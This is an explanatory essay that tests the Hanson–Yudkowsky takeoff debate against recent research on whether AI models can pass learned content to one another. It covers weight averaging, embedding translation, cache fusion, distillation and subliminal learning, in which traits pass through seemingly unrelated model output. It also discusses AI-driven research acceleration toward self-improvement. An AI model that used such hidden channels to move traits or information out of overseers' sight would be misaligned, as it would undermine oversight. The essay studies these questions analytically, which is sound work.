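Hanson remained sceptical about the urgency of AI risk. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into the problem, since people would know more about it later and could spend the resources on other things now. That advice is easier to accept if many projects improve in public view than if one might suddenly pull ahead.

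Yudkowsky moved further on trade. By his 2013 report he was taking a distributed takeoff more seriously, and he explained that AIs in such a takeoff might share their discoveries because an AI would gain more by selling a discovery than by keeping it, much as Stephen King gains more by selling a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers.

He also thought the outcome might be close enough for policy to decide it. He wrote that even if open-source AI would otherwise lead to a distributed takeoff, a project with enough money, computers and talented researchers might get far enough ahead to make the takeoff local.

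## Can AI systems now pass on what they have learned, and do the gains spread?

In 2023 a reviewer checked which predictions from the debate had held up and judged that Hanson had been right on this one. AI designs had converged, as he said they would. Nearly everyone now built neural networks, and many of those were transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017 that handles text, images and sound in much the same way. The reviewer thought learned content moved easily too. Programmers routinely reused networks trained on text or photographs in new programs, as the OverFeat researchers had done, and could sometimes blend two image generators by averaging the numbers inside them. Code improvements also spread, since a better transformer helps with speech, language and images.

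The verdict surprised several people who commented on the review. One would have given the point to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly train each new model from scratch. Another thought it nearly impossible for two language models to exchange knowledge except by training one on the other's output. Averaging two networks' weights (the numbers that training adjusts to store what a network learns) generally requires both networks to have started with the same weights and shared their early training. This commenter thought that ruled out most pairs of large models.

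But developers may also retrain because they would gain little by combining old models. Another commenter pointed out that most language models are trained on much the same text, so each has already learned most of what another could add. Retraining is therefore weak evidence because, like the scattered field of 2008, it has more than one explanation.

Researchers have since run several experiments that try to move something specific from one model to another, and these are more informative. Yudkowsky always accepted that an AI could learn for itself from raw data, so it matters in each experiment whether the second model receives what the first learned in finished form or has to learn it again.

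### Averaging the weights

A developer can make two copies of a language model, train one further on legal documents and the other on medical ones, and then average their weights. The merged model will often keep much of both skills. By 2022 researchers had done this with image classifiers as well as language models. This is a transfer of cognitive content in Yudkowsky's sense, because the merged model doesn't relearn anything. It is also easier than he expected, since he thought even AIs from one family would need "a fair amount of work" to share what they learn.

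A small invented network shows why the common start matters. It has two units and returns whatever number it receives. Each unit multiplies the input by one weight, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies what is left by a second weight. The network then adds the two results. In network A, both of the first unit's weights are 1 and both of the second unit's are −1. An input of 3 comes out of the first unit as 3, and an input of −3 comes out of the second as −3. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so it gives the same answers. But averaging the two networks' weights makes every weight zero, so the averaged network returns zero for every input.

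This is the item 612 problem from Yudkowsky's apple example. Both networks have learned the same thing but store it in different units. Here the problem is easy to fix by swapping B's units back before averaging. Real networks have thousands of units in each layer, and two networks trained separately may have no units that match exactly. Copies of one trained model avoid the problem because they inherit the same arrangement of units.

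### Translating between networks

Separately trained networks need some kind of translator. One test case is the text-embedding model, which search tools use to find documents by meaning. It turns a passage into a list of several hundred numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. But two models can give the same sentence completely different lists.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a translator on one model's lists for a million passages and another model's lists for a million different passages, so it never received the same passage in both forms. Training rewarded the translator when its translations resembled the second model's real output, when translating a list there and back returned the original, and when passages that were close together stayed close after translation.

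They then tested whether a translated list was nearer to the correct passage's list than to those of the other 8,191 passages in its batch. Their main comparison covered five models, three of them built on an earlier network called BERT. Without translation, the three BERT models matched one another's lists 99% to 100% of the time, while every other pair did no better than chance. So differences in design blocked the exchange, much as Yudkowsky expected. With the translator, every pair matched lists 82% to 100% of the time.

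The result weakens one part of the apple example, because the translator matched the two models' concepts without a shared apple. It could rely on the pattern of distances between concepts, for example that "apple" lies close to "pear" and far from "door hinge" in both models.

The translator was much less reliable on unfamiliar material. Jha and colleagues had trained it on search questions and passages from Wikipedia, and when they tried it on hospital records, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 84% to 1%. An embedding also represents only what another model made of a particular passage, so a system that receives it still can't process the next passage the way that model would.

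*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that comes closer to an exchange of thoughts between language models. As a language model reads a prompt, it stores a set of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), which it uses while writing its answer. This store, called the cache, holds the model's interpretation of the prompt so far. Fu and colleagues trained a separate small network, called a fuser, to convert one model's cache and add it to another's, without changing either language model.

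They tested this with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on questions about science, general knowledge and Chinese. Average accuracy was 6.4% to 14.2% higher than the individual models' accuracy, and about 3.1% to 5.4% higher than when the first model wrote out its analysis for the second to read. In one pair of small models, passing the cache took about 0.45 seconds per question, while passing text took 1.6 seconds. The written analyses in that pair averaged only 80 tokens. Longer ones might have narrowed the gap in accuracy, but they would have taken even more time.

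The models also tended to get different questions right, even when their overall scores were similar. This is some evidence that language models can be useful to one another.

Of these methods, passing a cache comes closest to what Yudkowsky doubted AIs could easily do. The receiver gets another model's processed understanding without relearning it or going through words. But that understanding covers only one prompt, and the receiver keeps nothing once the prompt is gone. Someone also has to train the fuser, and Fu and colleagues used 500,000 examples to do so. If each pair of sender and receiver needs its own fuser, connecting ten models in both directions takes ninety. Every language model in the experiment was a transformer, so the result doesn't show whether a transformer could make such an exchange with something as different as the symbolic programs of 2008. That question is less pressing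 now that AI architectures have converged, and the convergence itself counts in Hanson's favor.

### Learning from another model's output

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the text output of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The two can have entirely different designs, because the student needs only the teacher's text, which doesn't have to be converted from one design to the other.

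The student does relearn from data, which Yudkowsky allowed, but the data are no longer raw. A database of old chess games includes blunders by weak players, whereas a student of a strong chess program is trained on the move that program would choose in every position. Distillation therefore falls somewhere between Yudkowsky's two cases, because the teacher's concepts are not copied to the student, which builds its own from the teacher's answers.

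A model's output can also carry traits that no reader would find in it, an effect called subliminal learning. In the original experiments, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second copy of the model, trained on those numbers, also came to prefer owls. The preference didn't pass from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to a Qwen model.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether skills could pass in this way. They took a Qwen model that counted the letters in a list of words correctly 27.3% of the time and trained a copy, the teacher, until it reached 97.6%. They had the teacher answer unrelated requests and removed anything to do with letters or spelling, which left 11,000 examples. A fresh copy of the original model, the student, reached 44.1% after training on those examples, while a control trained on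 the original model's own answers scored 26.6%. When they restricted training to one part of the network in both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%.

They also taught a teacher model an arbitrary mathematical function, which it needed 50,000 examples to learn well. Its student saw only word lists and ordinary answers with all the digits removed, yet the student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the function's results, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token. Training on the words the teacher produced taught the student the format of the answers but nothing useful about the function.

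Then Dubiński and colleagues gave the Qwen teacher's unrelated answers to Nemotron, a model from a different family. Nemotron scored 9.5% on letter counting, while its control scored 9.3%. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%. Qwen's answers evidently carried something about letter counting that another Qwen model could learn but Nemotron could not.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that the barrier isn't absolute. The researchers worked mostly with small Pythia models, which are available in versions that differ in only one or two respects. They gave teacher models a preference for an animal, trained student models on numbers the teachers generated, and counted how often a student came to favour the animal more than any control did. The table gives some of their results. The gain is the rise in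 the probability that the student names the animal.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
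| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The fourth row closely matches Yudkowsky's apple example. The two networks had the same design, but they started from different random weights and were trained on their data in a different order, and the transfer almost disappeared. Even changing only the order of the data cut the typical gain from about 35 points to 6.

The last row fits his argument less well. Transfer between different designs was weak, but no weaker than between separately trained networks of one design. The comparison is rough, since the models also differ in size and the medians leave out the unsuccessful runs. Still, it suggests that a shared training history matters more than a shared architecture, at least among transformers. If so, Hanson's convergence on one design would not by itself let separately trained AIs directly share what they have learned.

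Tang and colleagues got a different result when students trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The preference then passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and students of the same model had no consistent advantage. This is probably partly because those probabilities include the teacher's raised probability for the animal's name, which means much the same thing in any model with that word in its vocabulary. When the researchers hid the animal names from the student in one variant of the experiment, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

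Larger models may be harder to influence through numbers alone. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen chat models in either direction. When OLMo teachers preferred tigers, for example, their Qwen students named tigers in 2.6% of answers, down from 8.4% before training.

Together these experiments support Yudkowsky's view that a network stores what it learns in a form suited to itself. They give less support to his conclusion that trade would be hard, because developers rarely need the hidden route. A developer who wanted Nemotron to count letters could ask the Qwen teacher many letter-counting questions and train Nemotron on the answers.

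### Do improvements spread between developers?

Developers already use distillation on a large scale. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes how distillation of American models has moved from university experiments into industry. The article is a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents.

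In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a second OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Because they started from Alibaba's weights, the researchers inherited everything that model had learned without having to convert it. They had no access to o1's weights, so they could draw only on its text.

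A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly. Once an American model has solved a hard problem, a Chinese team can reuse the solution indefinitely. Relearning may still be easier than translating, as Yudkowsky thought in 2008, but a good teacher model makes relearning much cheaper, which now helps rivals catch up.

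How much distillation helps is disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since the US government wants to restrict the practice and Chinese developers would like credit for their own work. The documents show that distillation is common, but not how much it contributes. Measuring that would require training comparable models with and without the American output.

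Distillation has limits even on the official's account. According to AsiaOne, it can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and developers still need advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Distillation also requires access to the teacher model. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, and neither has to release its best model.

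Anthropic's research shows how gains might stay inside one company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. According to a summary by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. This is an early and partial form of the feedback Yudkowsky described, with many people still involved.

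Outsiders can't see most of the reasons for that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Secrecy and incompatible architecture can both keep an improvement inside one project, but Anthropic's reason for secrecy counts somewhat against incompatibility. The company evidently thinks its rivals could make good use of the details of how it trains its models. They could probably do little with those details if their systems were as different as the designs Yudkowsky saw at AGI conferences. Anthropic may just be cautious, though, and even a rival with a very different system might benefit from learning which lines of research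 had worked.

If a secret leaks, rivals with similar systems can use it at once, but rivals with incompatible ones could have the complete source code and still need months to adapt it. A thief who stole a model's weights would get past both secrecy and incompatibility, because a copy runs with everything the original had learned.

Companies can also keep one model secret while selling access to another. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have internal models more powerful than the ones they release, and that the acceleration is visible only when those are counted. Rivals can distill the released models, but they can't query the internal ones, which a company would use to speed up its own research.
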